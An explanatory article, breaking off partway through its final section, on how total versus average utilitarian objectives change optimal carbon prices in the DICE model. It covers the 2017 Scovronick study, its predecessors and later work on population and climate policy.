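# Total versus average utilitarianism in optimal climate policy: the 2017 study by Scovronick and colleagues

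## Before 2017: how climate-economy models valued future people

The best climate policy depends partly on how many people will live in the future and partly on whether society counts a larger population as good in itself. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, measured both effects with a leading climate-economy model. When they replaced a low United Nations population forecast with a high one, the best carbon price for 2025 rose by 85% under a rule that counts total wellbeing, but by only 5% under one that counts average wellbeing.

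Calculating a carbon price requires ethical assumptions. Economists had argued over some of these for years before 2017, but they had mostly not examined the assumption about population.

### The social cost of carbon and the DICE model

A driver pays for petrol but not for the warming that the exhaust will cause. Economists measure that harm with the social cost of carbon (SCC), the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide, in today's dollars. A carbon tax equal to the SCC makes the driver pay the full cost of the trip. If the world follows the best possible path of emissions, the SCC and the right carbon price are equal, so Scovronick and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably.

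*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Fleurbaey, Ferranna and colleagues, 2018), which shares five authors with the 2017 study, breaks the calculation into four steps. An analyst projects how an extra ton of emissions changes the climate at every future date, works out the physical consequences, puts a money value on them, and converts those future losses into present dollars. The first two steps are empirical, but the last two require value judgements, such as how much a dollar of harm in 2100 matters compared with a dollar today.

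The final conversion requires a social objective, or social welfare function, which is a formula that scores a whole future. Suppose an extra ton emitted today lowers the score by 30 units, and taking one dollar of consumption from people today lowers it by 1 unit. The SCC is then the ratio of the two, $30. A different formula can give a different ratio even if the climate science stays the same.

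William Nordhaus's Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model, DICE, is one of the main tools for this work. It treats the world as a single region. Labour, capital and technology produce output, which produces emissions, and the ratio of emissions to output changes over time. Emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces later output by a percentage. The damage curve is based on 13 published estimates of the harm from a given amount of warming. It rises with the square of temperature and includes no tipping points.

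Cutting emissions costs money almost at once, while most of the avoided damage lies decades or centuries ahead. DICE therefore weighs consumption by people now against consumption by people later, and searches for the path of carbon prices that scores highest on the social objective. To calculate the score, the standard version converts average consumption in each period into wellbeing, multiplies it by the number of people alive, and discounts the result more heavily the later the period. It then adds up the results for all periods.

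### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

Two ethical parameters in that formula attracted most of the attention. One, pure time preference, is the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. At 1.5% a year, wellbeing a century from now counts about 23% as much as the same wellbeing today. At 0.1%, it counts about 90% as much.

Inequality aversion is a parameter that sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. If it is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich; if it is 2, a quarter as much. In most climate models future people are richer than present people, so a high value weakens the case for spending on mitigation, which looks like a transfer from the poor to the rich.

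Economists combine the two parameters in the Ramsey formula:

social discount rate ≈ pure time preference + (growth rate of consumption × inequality aversion)

The formula is named after Frank Ramsey, who objected strongly to pure time preference. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is about 2.1% with the values in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British Treasury (time preference of 0.1% and inequality aversion of 1.01). It is 4.4% with the values Nordhaus chose for the 2013 version of DICE (1.5% and 1.45). A dollar of damage in a hundred years is worth about 12 cents today at the lower rate and a little over 1 cent at the higher one.

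Stern estimated the social cost of carbon (SCC) at $85 per ton of carbon dioxide, and Nordhaus in 2008 estimated it at about $8. Fleurbaey and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to ethical values, because the two analyses made comparable assumptions about the climate and the size of its effects. Stern held that the only good reason to discount future wellbeing is the chance that humanity will no longer exist, which he put at one in a thousand per year. Nordhaus chose his parameters to produce a discount rate in line with market returns on investment.

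In 2007, the *Journal of Economic Literature* published two responses to Stern, both titled *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*. Nordhaus (2007) objected that Stern's conclusion "depends decisively" on near-zero time preference together with a particular utility function. Weitzman (2007) also traced the formal result mainly to the low discount rate, but added that economists are much less sure than they think about which rate to use for climate change. Fleurbaey and colleagues are sceptical of using markets to choose the rate. Stock returns of 5–6% include a reward for risk, which is different from impatience, and investors planning for themselves and their children have no special authority over what a society owes to people living a century from now.

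Ethical parameters clearly have a large effect on the SCC, but they probably do not explain the whole tenfold gap. *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024) keeps one model and changes only the parameters. It gives $48.8 per tonne of carbon for time preference of 0.1% and inequality aversion of 1, against $15.4 for the values Nordhaus preferred in 1992 (3% and 1) and $15.8 for those of 2014 (1.5% and 1.5). The first figure is about three times the other two. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so these figures are not comparable with Stern's $85. Nordhaus halved the rate of time preference between 1992 and 2014, but this had almost no effect on the SCC because the higher inequality aversion cancelled it out. His estimate had risen to $31 a ton of carbon dioxide by 2017 because of a more refined description of the economy.

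Stern and Nordhaus did agree on one part of the formula. Both multiplied average wellbeing in each period by the number of people alive.

### Total and average utilitarianism

That multiplication comes from total utilitarianism (TU), the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. If one future has 10 people with a wellbeing of 8 each, and another has 30 people with a wellbeing of 3 each, the totals are 80 and 90, so a total utilitarian prefers the larger population.

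Average utilitarianism (AU) holds that the best outcome is the one with the highest wellbeing per person. An average utilitarian therefore prefers the smaller population, with an average of 8, to the larger one, with an average of 3. The extra 20 people make the future better only if they raise the average.

Each view has a notorious consequence, and Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) set out both in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*. TU implies that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one in which everybody's life is barely worth living, provided that it is large enough. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 have a total of one trillion, while two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 have a total of two trillion. Calling the second population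 better seems plainly wrong to many people, and some philosophers reject TU for this reason alone.

AU avoids that result but leads to what Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are full of suffering than people whose lives are worth living. In a population of 100 people at a wellbeing of 10, adding one person at minus 10 lowers the average to 9.8, while adding 50 people at 4, a level at which life is still worth living, lowers it to 8. An average utilitarian must therefore prefer to add the one person who suffers.

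Philosophers have proposed many alternatives, but none has settled the dispute, so a modeller who multiplies by population is taking a side in it. Some theories avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by accepting the Sadistic Conclusion. Arrhenius and others have proved impossibility theorems showing that every possible theory conflicts with at least one belief about population that most people find compelling. Public opinion does not settle the dispute either. Fleurbaey and colleagues cite survey work by Dean Spears, published in 2017, in which both the total and the average view found support.

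All these examples involve adding people, but in climate models before 2017, policy could not change the size of the population. The dispute might therefore seem irrelevant to those models.

### Averages over time

In *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, Broome (1992) had already explained why the choice between total and average utilitarianism can make a difference. "Average wellbeing" has no single meaning when people live at different times, and Broome discussed several versions.

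One version of average utilitarianism takes the average wellbeing of everyone alive at each moment and adds up the averages. Broome described this version as the most common in economics, but thought it absurd as a general theory because it implies that the death of anyone below the average is an improvement. Floods that killed poor Bangladeshis would therefore count as good. Another version averages lifetime wellbeing within each generation, or cohort, and adds up those averages. This removes the problem about deaths, but gives a person in a small cohort more weight than a person in a large one. If one person gains 10 units of wellbeing, the average rises by 2 in a cohort of 5 but by 1 in a cohort of 10.

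Because the world's population was growing, the cohort average gives less weight to a benefit for a later person than to the same benefit for an earlier one. It therefore favours long-term projects less than total utilitarianism does, and Broome noted that this holds even for projects that don't affect how many people live. The same arithmetic applies to averages taken period by period, such as the one Scovronick and colleagues later put into DICE. Broome's complaint about deaths doesn't apply within their model, where no policy can change the population, but people in populous periods still get less weight.

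A third possibility is a single average over everyone who ever lives. Broome objected that the hardships of the Stone Age would then affect whether more births are good today, because they lower the average that new lives have to exceed. Leaving out the dead does not help much, since the assessment of a policy would then depend on when it was made. Broome concluded that economists had adopted averages mainly as an ad hoc way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and he rejected every version.

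Economists continued to use averages of wellbeing. Partha Dasgupta discussed the ambiguity of such averages in 2001 and described a "dynamic" version, which divides discounted total wellbeing by discounted total population. Kenneth Arrow, Dasgupta and Karl-Göran Mäler used that version in 2003, and Geir Asheim used one close to the period-by-period average in 2004. This work examined how a country should account for its savings and natural wealth when its population changes, and it had little influence on the people who built climate models.

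### Population in the climate models

Wexler (1996), in *Improving Population Assumptions in Greenhouse Gas Emissions Models*, surveyed nine of the models in use in the 1990s. The models differed in most other ways, but all nine used a population forecast that nothing in the model could change. Modellers apparently thought the effects of climate and income on births and deaths were too uncertain to include. The three models built to weigh the costs and benefits of climate policy, including DICE, all relied explicitly or implicitly on a total utilitarian objective, which Wexler called "Benthamite" after Jeremy Bentham.

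Wexler also saw that this mattered for policy, because population growth in a total objective gives the future more weight, while time preference gives it less. If the population eventually levelled off at half the expected size, the present generation would have roughly twice as much weight relative to the future. Nordhaus had found in 1994 that DICE's results were more sensitive to population growth than to any other input, including time preference. A high forecast of 27 billion people in 2100 nearly tripled the optimal carbon tax.

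At least one pair of economists had tried both kinds of objective. Kelly and Kolstad (1999), in *Malthus and Climate Change*, built a model much like DICE and set it up once with the discounted sum of wellbeing per person and once with that sum weighted by population. The weighted version called for larger emission cuts in the near term because it discounted the future less. But they were mainly interested in what happens to the climate if population and productivity do not stop growing when models assume they will. They presented the choice of objective as a technical variant and did not discuss it as a question about the value of additional people.

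Most research on population and climate dealt with emissions. Demographers and economists estimated how much an extra person adds to them, and the evidence up to 2012 suggested that emissions from energy rise roughly in proportion to population. Using a conservative value for the damage, Wexler estimated that greenhouse gases alone cost society about $850 for each birth in poorer countries and $3,000 in richer ones. Brian O'Neill and Wexler returned to this cost in 2000 and acknowledged that comparing welfare across populations of different sizes "introduces profound theoretical issues". Such estimates include the cost of an additional person to everyone else but not the value of that person's own life, on which TU and AU differ.

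The question had reached official reports by the mid-2010s. Arrhenius and colleagues quote the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which asked whether society should promote total wellbeing, average wellbeing or something else, and said the answer would make a great difference. According to Scovronick and colleagues, all the leading optimising models still maximised total wellbeing, discounted over time, with a fixed population path. They also report that major assessments did not routinely test other population forecasts.

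Scovronick and colleagues thought that economists had studied time preference and inequality aversion thoroughly but had hardly looked at how society should value population. This is a fair description, though Wexler's survey and Kelly and Kolstad's two objectives had given the question some attention. Scovronick and colleagues found the neglect especially surprising because governments can influence the size of the future population, through schooling and family planning for example, but no policy can alter the time preference and inequality aversion parameters that economists had debated for a decade.

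## The 2017 experiment: how each objective changes the optimal carbon price

Scovronick and colleagues kept the 2013 version of DICE almost intact, varying the population forecast and the social objective. They used Nordhaus's ethical parameters, with pure time preference of 1.5% a year and inequality aversion of 1.45. Every run started from a carbon price of $1 a ton in 2010.

Scovronick and colleagues' only other change was to fix the savings rate at 25.8% of output. In the official version of DICE, the rate responds to climate damage and climate policy, but they thought that the climate hardly affects how much society wants to save. When they let the rate vary again under the total objective, carbon prices were very similar.

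The population forecasts came from the United Nations' 2015 revision. UN-medium is the path the UN considered most likely, while UN-high and UN-low assume half a child more and half a child fewer per woman. By 2050 the medium path reaches 9.7 billion people and the low path 8.7 billion. The UN forecasts stopped at 2100 but DICE runs for 300 years, so Scovronick and colleagues assumed that each path's 2100 growth rate would fade steadily to zero by 2195. Because this rules out any dramatic change after 2100, they added an "Ultralow" path, in which fertility settles at 1.5 children per woman, life expectancy approaches 100 and the population keeps shrinking.

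### The two formulas

The standard DICE objective is a discounted form of total utilitarianism (TU):

TU score = Σ L(t) × u(c(t)) / (1 + ρ)^t

Here L(t) is the number of people alive in period t, c(t) is their average consumption, u converts consumption into wellbeing, and ρ is pure time preference. The sign Σ means "add up over all periods". For average utilitarianism (AU), Scovronick and colleagues removed L(t) and left everything else alone:

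Period-average score = Σ u(c(t)) / (1 + ρ)^t

As Wexler had noticed, population growth under TU works like a lower discount rate. If time preference is 1.5% and the population grows by 0.8% a year, discounting reduces the weight of average wellbeing a century from now to about 0.23 under the period average. Under TU the weight is about 0.50, because there are then 2.2 times as many people.

The same difference carries over to the social cost of carbon (SCC). Let d(t) be the consumption that one extra ton emitted today costs each person alive in year t, and let v(t) be the value of a dollar to that person relative to its value to someone today. Then:

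SCC under TU = Σ L(t) × d(t) × v(t) / (1 + ρ)^t

SCC under the period average = Σ L(0) × d(t) × v(t) / (1 + ρ)^t

The second formula contains today's population, L(0), because taking a dollar from people today lowers their average by only 1/L(0) dollars. In effect, the period-average objective weights climate damage as if the population stayed at its present size. Warming in DICE removes a percentage of output, so each person loses roughly the same amount whether 8 billion or 16 billion people are alive in 2100. The larger population therefore doubles the damage counted under TU but makes little difference under the period average.

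### Carbon prices under each population forecast

Scovronick and colleagues found that, with the total objective, replacing UN-low with UN-high raised the optimal carbon price by 85% in 2025 and 120% in 2050. It also brought the end of the world's carbon dioxide emissions forward by more than half a century. On the Ultralow path, complete decarbonisation was never worth its cost.

With the period-average objective, the same change in forecast raised the 2025 price by only 5%. The price paths stayed close for decades and then slowly separated.

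Each percentage shows how much the optimal carbon price changes between two population forecasts under one objective. The percentages do not compare TU with AU on the same forecast, so they do not mean that a total utilitarian should set a carbon price 80% higher than an average utilitarian should.

Under total utilitarianism (TU), population growth affects the optimal carbon price about as much as the disagreement between Nordhaus and Stern over time preference. Scovronick and colleagues asked how far they would have to lower the rate of time preference on the smaller population paths to match the carbon prices of UN-high. They chose the rates that minimized the squared differences over the whole price path. The rate had to fall from 1.5%, the value Nordhaus uses, to 0.75% for UN-medium and to 0.1%, Stern's value, for UN-low.

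Even with the UN-high population projection and a time preference of 0.1%, near-term carbon prices stayed below those under all of Stern's values, because inequality aversion remained at 1.45 instead of Stern's 1.01. But the dates of complete decarbonisation were close, at 2055 with UN-high and 2050 with Stern's values.

### Separating the weighting effect from the emissions effect

A larger population raises the carbon price under TU for two reasons. More people would suffer from future damage, which is the weighting effect, and a larger population produces and emits more, which is the emissions effect. The two occur together in an ordinary run. Scovronick and colleagues separated them by using one population path to calculate output and emissions and another to calculate the score.

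One of these hybrid runs used the UN-high population in the economy and the UN-low population in the objective, which is like a world of few people who each pollute a great deal. The other run reversed the two, which is like a world of many people who each pollute little.

For the first few decades, the carbon price in each hybrid run closely followed the price in the ordinary run with the same population in its objective. The population in the economy had little effect because most of the additional emissions were still far off, while the additional people already counted in the objective. The two hybrid price paths crossed in the late 21st century. After about a century, the additional emissions affected the price more than counting the additional people in the objective did.

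The period-average prices differ little in 2025 and more later on because that objective leaves out population, which removes the weighting effect and leaves mostly the emissions effect. The hybrid run with high emissions and low weighting behaved much like the period-average objective with UN-high. The match is only approximate because the low population path still changes over time, which somewhat influences the weights.

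DICE may understate how much population affects emissions. In the model, a 1% larger population raises output and emissions by 0.7%, while earlier research suggested a roughly proportional rise. Scovronick and colleagues cite two studies in which population may matter much more than income per person, and they accept that their results may understate the climate benefit of a smaller population. If so, the 5% figure, which depends mainly on emissions, is probably somewhat low. A stronger emissions effect would probably change the 85% figure less, since most of it comes from weighting.

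### Which regions matter

Scovronick and colleagues also ran a version of RICE, the regional counterpart of DICE, which divides the world into 12 regions with their own populations, productivity and climate damage. The optimal price in 2025 was $30.37 a ton with the UN-medium population projection in every region and $23.53 with UN-low.

Almost all of that fall came from poorer regions. When only the developing regions followed UN-low, the price fell to $23.97. Switching sub-Saharan Africa alone to UN-low lowered the price by 10.9%, compared with 3.0% for India, 2.5% for China and 0.4% for the United States. The population forecasts differ most for developing countries, especially those in Africa.

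The regional model therefore supports the finding that carbon prices under TU are sensitive to population. It gives weaker support to the contrast with AU, because the regional results in the appendix all use the total objective. The single-region comparison is broader, because Scovronick and colleagues ran both objectives on 16 population scenarios, including probabilistic UN forecasts and the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which climate researchers use widely.

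### Why more people can mean less warming

In the model, a larger population lowered the optimal peak temperature under both objectives, even though more people produce more emissions. The reduction was greater under TU.

With a larger population, the temperature peaks earlier and at a lower level because emissions stop sooner. DICE includes a "backstop price", at which carbon-free technologies can compete with all fossil fuels. Once the carbon price reaches it, the economy decarbonises completely. A larger population raises the SCC, so the carbon price reaches the backstop sooner, and the earlier end to emissions outweighs the higher emissions before it.

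Economic theory does not guarantee this, because the effect of additional emissions could in principle dominate under either objective. The only firm prediction is that population growth lowers the optimal peak by more (or raises it by less) under TU than under the period average, because TU also has the weighting effect.

Stuart Gaffin and Brian O'Neill had found the reverse in 1997, using the 1994 version of DICE: a larger population led to a higher optimal peak temperature. Scovronick and colleagues traced the disagreement to a mistake in the old model. DICE1994 assumed that eliminating a given fraction of emissions would take a growing share of output over time, when the share should shrink as technology improves. As a result, complete decarbonisation never happened in the model, so a higher carbon price could not bring it forward, and a larger population led to more emissions and more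 warming.

Nordhaus later acknowledged the error, which had little effect on policy in the short run but a large effect in the long run. Scovronick and colleagues also put the old cost assumption into DICE2013 and got results like those of 1997. This is good evidence that the cost assumption, rather than another revision between 1994 and 2013, caused the reversal. The temperature result therefore depends on carbon-free technology becoming cheap enough to replace fossil fuels completely.

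### The 5% depends on which average is used

An average utilitarian could instead use the single average over everyone who ever lives, which Broome had also discussed:

All-lives average = Σ L(t) × u(c(t)) / Σ L(t)

Because the population in DICE is fixed, the all-lives average divides every policy's score by the same number of people, say 18 billion. This doesn't change which policy scores highest, so the average gives the same optimal carbon price as an undiscounted total.

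AU and TU remain equivalent under discounting, provided that the discount applies to the number of people as well as to their wellbeing. Fleurbaey and colleagues explain that it should apply to both because, if only wellbeing were discounted, the average could rise when the same people lived earlier, even with nobody better off. Dasgupta's "dynamic" average discounts both, and Scovronick and colleagues set it aside in their appendix because it would give the same results as TU on a fixed population path. Fleurbaey and colleagues likewise state that the simplest forms of AU and TU, discounted or not, give the same SCC when policy cannot affect population.

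The period average can rank policies differently from both. In an example with no discounting, 8 billion people are alive now and 10 billion different people are alive later. A mitigation policy lowers the wellbeing of each present person by 0.11 and raises that of each later person by 0.10.

| Measure | Change now | Change later | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | −0.88 billion | +1.00 billion | +0.12 billion |
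| All-lives average | | | +0.007 |
| Sum of period averages | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.01 |

The total and the average over all 18 billion lives both rise. The sum of the period averages falls, so an analyst using that objective would reject the policy. That objective gives each later person only 80% of the weight of a present person, because the later group is larger. Broome had criticised this feature of period averages in 1992.

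The 85% and 5% figures therefore compare TU with only one kind of average. With the dynamic average, moving from UN-low to UN-high would have raised the 2025 carbon price by 85%, just as under TU. The experiment establishes that near-term climate policy is insensitive to population for people who think each period should count equally, apart from discounting, however many people live in it, but not for average utilitarians in general.

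Scovronick and colleagues chose the period average because it contrasts clearly with TU and fits easily into DICE, which already calculates average wellbeing for each period. These are sensible reasons for a modelling exercise, but they do not make the period average the best statement of AU.

They also pointed out that the period average avoids the Stone Age problem that Broome had raised, because it adds up separate periods. But the distant past could not have affected the carbon prices in their experiment. On a fixed population path, past lives add the same amount to the numerator of the all-lives average under every policy, and the same number to the denominator, so they don't change the ranking of policies. The past causes a problem only when an analyst compares populations of different sizes.

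For a similar reason, the optimal carbon price does not depend on the critical level, the wellbeing above which an added life makes the world better. A total utilitarian who uses a critical level subtracts it from each person's wellbeing before adding up the results. With a fixed population, this lowers every policy's total by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

### What has changed since 2017

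The 85% and the 5% come from a 2013 model and 2015 population forecasts, and economists have since revised both. The weighting effect remains, however, because the objective in DICE-2023 is still the discounted sum of average wellbeing multiplied by population, with population as a fixed input (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024, *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*).

The size of the effect may well differ in the new model, because much else has changed. Damage at 3 °C of warming is now 3.1% of output, almost twice the figure in the 2016 version, and includes an allowance for tipping points. Barrage and Nordhaus's 2023 working paper cut time preference from 1.5% to 1.0% and raised inequality aversion from 1.45 to 1.5. The published version, which has the same title, then added adjustments for uncertain economic growth and for the riskiness of climate investments, which produce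 a discount rate of 4.5% in the near term and lower rates later. Lower rates make distant populations matter more under TU, so the 2017 percentages can't be assumed to apply to the new model.

The US federal government has largely stopped using the SCC. Kemp and Van Doren (2025), in *How Should We Value the Future?*, recount that official estimates fell from $42 a ton under Obama to $7 or less in Trump's first term, then rose to $190 under Biden. They attribute much of the movement to the discount rate. The $190 estimate drew largely on the GIVE model. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) reports a preferred estimate of $185 from that model at a 2% discount rate, based on a range of possible population and economic futures.

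An executive order of January 2025 criticised the calculation of the social cost of carbon as illogical and politicised. That May, the White House issued guidance (Clark 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*) ordering agencies to stop putting a money value on climate damage unless a statute plainly requires it (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). The White House still listed the guidance among its memoranda in July 2026. In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency went further and repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, on which it had based federal emission limits for vehicles (Resources for the Future, *Losing the Endangerment Finding*).

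In 2024, the United Nations projected that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, 700 million fewer than it had expected a decade earlier (*UN projects world population to peak within this century*, 2024). The 2024 edition was still the UN Population Division's flagship forecast in October 2026.

The larger revision is to the centuries after 2100, for which Scovronick and colleagues assumed that population growth would fade to zero. The demographer Samir KC has extended four of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways to 2300, and IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) summarises the results. In the central scenario, the population falls by 58% after 2100, to about 4.2 billion. In 2300, the scenarios range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion, a 16-fold gap, compared with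 1.6-fold in 2100.

How much this matters for today's carbon price depends on the rate of time preference. At 1.5% a year, wellbeing in 2200 has about 7% of the weight of wellbeing in 2025 before population enters the calculation, so even large differences in the 23rd century have little effect on the price. At 0.1%, it has about 84%. A shrinking population reverses the weighting effect. If 4.2 billion people are alive in 2300, roughly half as many as in 2024, their average wellbeing gets about half as much weight under TU as under the period average, so damage in that period adds less to the carbon price under TU.

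## 2017 to 2025: whether a smaller population would be better

Many researchers have recommended slower population growth as a climate policy because fewer people emit less. Scovronick and colleagues estimated how much cheaper mitigation would be if the world followed UN-low instead of UN-medium, and asked whether the smaller population would be better overall. Both answers depend on whether one uses total utilitarianism (TU) or average utilitarianism (AU). Later research has mostly examined whether lower fertility can reduce the population soon enough to affect warming, as the recommendation assumes.

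### Mitigation savings

For these estimates, both populations had to stay within the same temperature limit, either 2 °C or 3 °C. Both limits require more mitigation than the optimal policy in DICE.

Under TU with a 2 °C limit, the smaller population saves about $30 billion in 2020 and $157 billion in 2050. In 2050, mitigation costs each person $481 out of an average output of $21,691 on UN-medium, and $471 out of $22,045 on UN-low. As shares of output, these are 2.22% and 2.14%. The saving is the difference between the two shares, applied to the smaller population:

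(481 / 21,691 − 471 / 22,045) × $22,045 ≈ $18 per person

$18 × 8.71 billion people ≈ $157 billion

Scovronick and colleagues compared costs as shares of output because the two economies differ in size. The total global costs differ by $577 billion, mostly because the smaller population has fewer people to pay them.

Under AU, the near-term savings are almost zero, and with a 2 °C limit they are slightly negative in the first few periods. Larger savings come only much later. TU saves far more in the near term because of the weighting effect. With fewer future people to protect, a total utilitarian spends less on early mitigation, which accounts for much of the near-term saving. Lower emissions cannot explain the difference between TU and AU, since the populations are the same under both objectives.

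Scovronick and colleagues also held mitigation spending fixed as a share of output and let emissions differ. With no mitigation, total emissions were 37% lower under UN-low than under UN-medium. With enough spending to keep UN-medium within 2 °C, they were only 3% lower. A smaller population therefore reduces emissions much less if the world is already decarbonising quickly.

### Paying for contraception and schooling

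The savings could in principle pay for programmes that lower fertility. Scovronick and colleagues cite estimates that giving all women in developing countries access to modern contraception would cost another $5 billion a year, and that giving every child in low and lower-middle-income countries a good education would cost another $40 billion a year. Under total utilitarianism, the 2020 saving would cover the contraception, and the 2030 saving of $61 billion would cover both. Wealthier regions would save the most per person and are also best able to provide the money.

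This comparison does not show that the programmes would produce the savings. UN-low assumes half a child fewer per woman in every region, including rich countries where schooling and contraception are already widely available. Scovronick and colleagues call this assumption crude and acknowledge a debate about how much policy can lower fertility. They also warn that some past population policies were coercive and did harm, sometimes without slowing growth much. More education could raise emissions per person by making people more productive.

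UN-low was also unlikely according to the UN's projections. It puts the population in 2050 at 8.71 billion, well below 9.28 billion, the bottom of the UN's 95% range. By the same arithmetic, a population at the bottom of that range would save roughly $70 billion in 2050, less than half as much as under UN-low. Scovronick and colleagues cite Abel and colleagues, who found that meeting the UN's development goals would bring the population in 2100 below the range and suggested that the range is too narrow.

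### Why cheaper mitigation does not settle the question

A smaller population could make mitigation cheaper and still be worse overall, if the people who were never born would have had good lives. Scovronick and colleagues therefore scored each population path as a whole, under the best climate policy for that path. The table shows the total utilitarian (TU) scores for three critical levels, with UN-medium set to 100.

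| Objective | UN-high | UN-medium | UN-low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU (period average) | 99.5 | 100 | 100.6 |
| TU, critical level of $3,775 a year (DICE default) | 192.3 | 100 | 40.4 |
| TU, critical level of $730.50 | 144.0 | 100 | 71.1 |
| TU, critical level that rounds to $0 | 133.6 | 100 | 77.7 |

Under average utilitarianism, the smaller population is slightly better because people are a little better off on average, and the absence of the additional people a larger population would include doesn't count as a loss. Under total utilitarianism, the smaller population is much worse.

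Scovronick and colleagues thought the climate literature had missed a tension. A standard climate-economy model can support reducing population growth for the climate's sake only if its objective resembles average utilitarianism, but all the leading optimising models use total utilitarianism. An economist who takes a carbon price from DICE and also recommends a smaller population is relying on two conflicting views of what additional lives are worth. Total utilitarianism could still favour slower population growth, but only if slower growth raised average wellbeing in other ways by enough to outweigh the smaller number of lives.

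The size of the TU percentages means little, because it depends on the critical level. With a critical level of a, the TU score becomes:

Σ L(t) × [u(c(t)) − u(a)] / (1 + ρ)^t

The critical level therefore subtracts u(a) × Σ L(t) / (1 + ρ)^t from the total. This amount cannot affect the optimal carbon price when the population path is fixed, but it varies with population, so it can change which of two population paths scores higher.

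Only a very high critical level reverses the ranking. UN-high and UN-low tie at $43,915 a year, roughly the United Kingdom's output per person at the time. The larger population still scores higher at $10,000, a level Scovronick and colleagues already considered too high because it implies that adding people with the average income of Morocco or Ukraine makes the world worse.

However, DICE probably exaggerates the advantage of the larger population under TU, because it assigns everyone the world's average consumption. The UN paths differ most in poorer countries, where many of the additional people would consume less than that average.

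### Lutz's objection

In *How population growth relates to climate change*, a commentary in the same journal as the study, the demographer Wolfgang Lutz accepted that the choice between total and average utilitarianism mattered as much as the disputed discount rates. But he doubted that climate-economy models were a good guide to policy, because they treat income as wellbeing and people as passive victims of climate change who cannot adapt to it.

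Lutz considered education the most important omission. Educated people tend to be healthier and earn more, and they may cope better with a changing climate. Women with more schooling also tend to have fewer children. Population and average wellbeing are therefore linked, whereas a modeller who changes only the population forecast in DICE treats them as independent.

Lutz compared two of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. In SSP1, education expands rapidly and the population peaks at about 8.5 billion around mid-century. In SSP3, progress in education stalls and the population reaches almost 13 billion by 2100. Lutz judged SSP1 better under both AU and TU, reasoning that the two futures differ more in average wellbeing than in population.

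That judgement may be right, but Lutz gave no figures for wellbeing to support it. With 13 billion people in one future and 8.5 billion in the other, average wellbeing (measured from the critical level) would have to be about 50% higher in the smaller population for the totals to match. The comparison also stops in 2100, while DICE includes people for another two centuries. The two pathways differ in technology and economic development too, so even if SSP1 clearly came out better, that would be a better argument for education than for a smaller population as such.

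### How quickly lower fertility could affect warming

Casey and Galor (2017), in *Is faster economic growth compatible with reductions in carbon emissions?*, made one of the more optimistic estimates of what lower fertility could do. They used data from about 150 countries between 1950 and 2010. In their preferred analysis, a 1% larger population was associated with 1.4% higher emissions, while 1% higher income per person was associated with only 0.2% higher emissions. When they applied these results to an economic model of Nigeria, moving from the UN's medium fertility forecast to its low one reduced yearly emissions by 10% in 2055 and 35% in 2100, and raised income per person by 15% in 2100.

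The 35% applies to one country's emissions in one year, while warming depends on cumulative global emissions. Casey and Galor thought it highly unlikely that population policy would be the main source of emission cuts, because many of the largest emitters already have slow population growth.

Budolfson and Spears, who both worked on the 2017 study, explained in *Population Ethics and the Prospects for Fertility Policy as Climate Mitigation Policy* (2021) that population momentum limits what any fertility policy can achieve in the next few decades. A country with a young population has more girls than women of childbearing age. As the girls grow up, the number of births can keep rising even if each woman has fewer children than her mother did.

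As a limiting case, Budolfson and Spears supposed that fertility and mortality everywhere had moved to replacement levels in 2015. No known policy could do this, and the population would still reach 9 billion by 2060. Without further climate policy, DICE projected peak warming of 6.4 °C for this population, compared with 7.1 °C on the UN's median path. The 0.7 °C reduction is worth having, but the remaining warming would still be disastrous. Under the carbon tax that was optimal for each population, warming was slightly higher with the smaller population, at 3.2 °C instead of 3.1 °C, because its optimal tax was lower.

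Fertility has the most room to fall in sub-Saharan Africa, where emissions per person are low. Budolfson and Spears also doubted that contraception alone would lower fertility quickly. Household surveys from developing countries show that women have more children where they want more. This evidence weakens the suggestion that closing the $5 billion funding gap would put the world on a path like UN-low, though better access to contraception has other benefits.

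### The 2025 comparison

In *Is Less Really More?*, Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025) asked how much warmer the world would be if its population did not shrink. The five authors include Budolfson and Spears, who also contributed to the earlier work, so the paper is not an independent check on it. All five belong to the Population Wellbeing Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin, and the Musk Foundation paid for part of the research.

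They start with a simple formula. Suppose emissions per person fall by a fraction d each year and the population grows by a fraction g. If the world emits E this year, then:

all future emissions = E / (d − g)

If emissions per person fall by 1.8% a year and the population shrinks by 0.2% a year, future emissions equal 50 years of emissions at today's rate, about as much as humanity has already emitted. If the population stays constant instead, they equal about 56 years' worth, which raises total emissions, past and future, by only 5 or 6%. The increase is small because the constant population takes decades to become much larger than the shrinking one, and by then each person emits much less.

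The main analysis uses a modified version of DICE with two population paths. "Depopulation" follows the UN's medium forecast to 2100, after which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. In "Stabilization", no country's fertility is below 2.04 from now on, and the population levels off at about 13.5 billion. Emissions per unit of output follow the same course on both paths. The Stabilization population is more than 10% larger than the Depopulation one only after 2080, but it is 90% larger by 2200.

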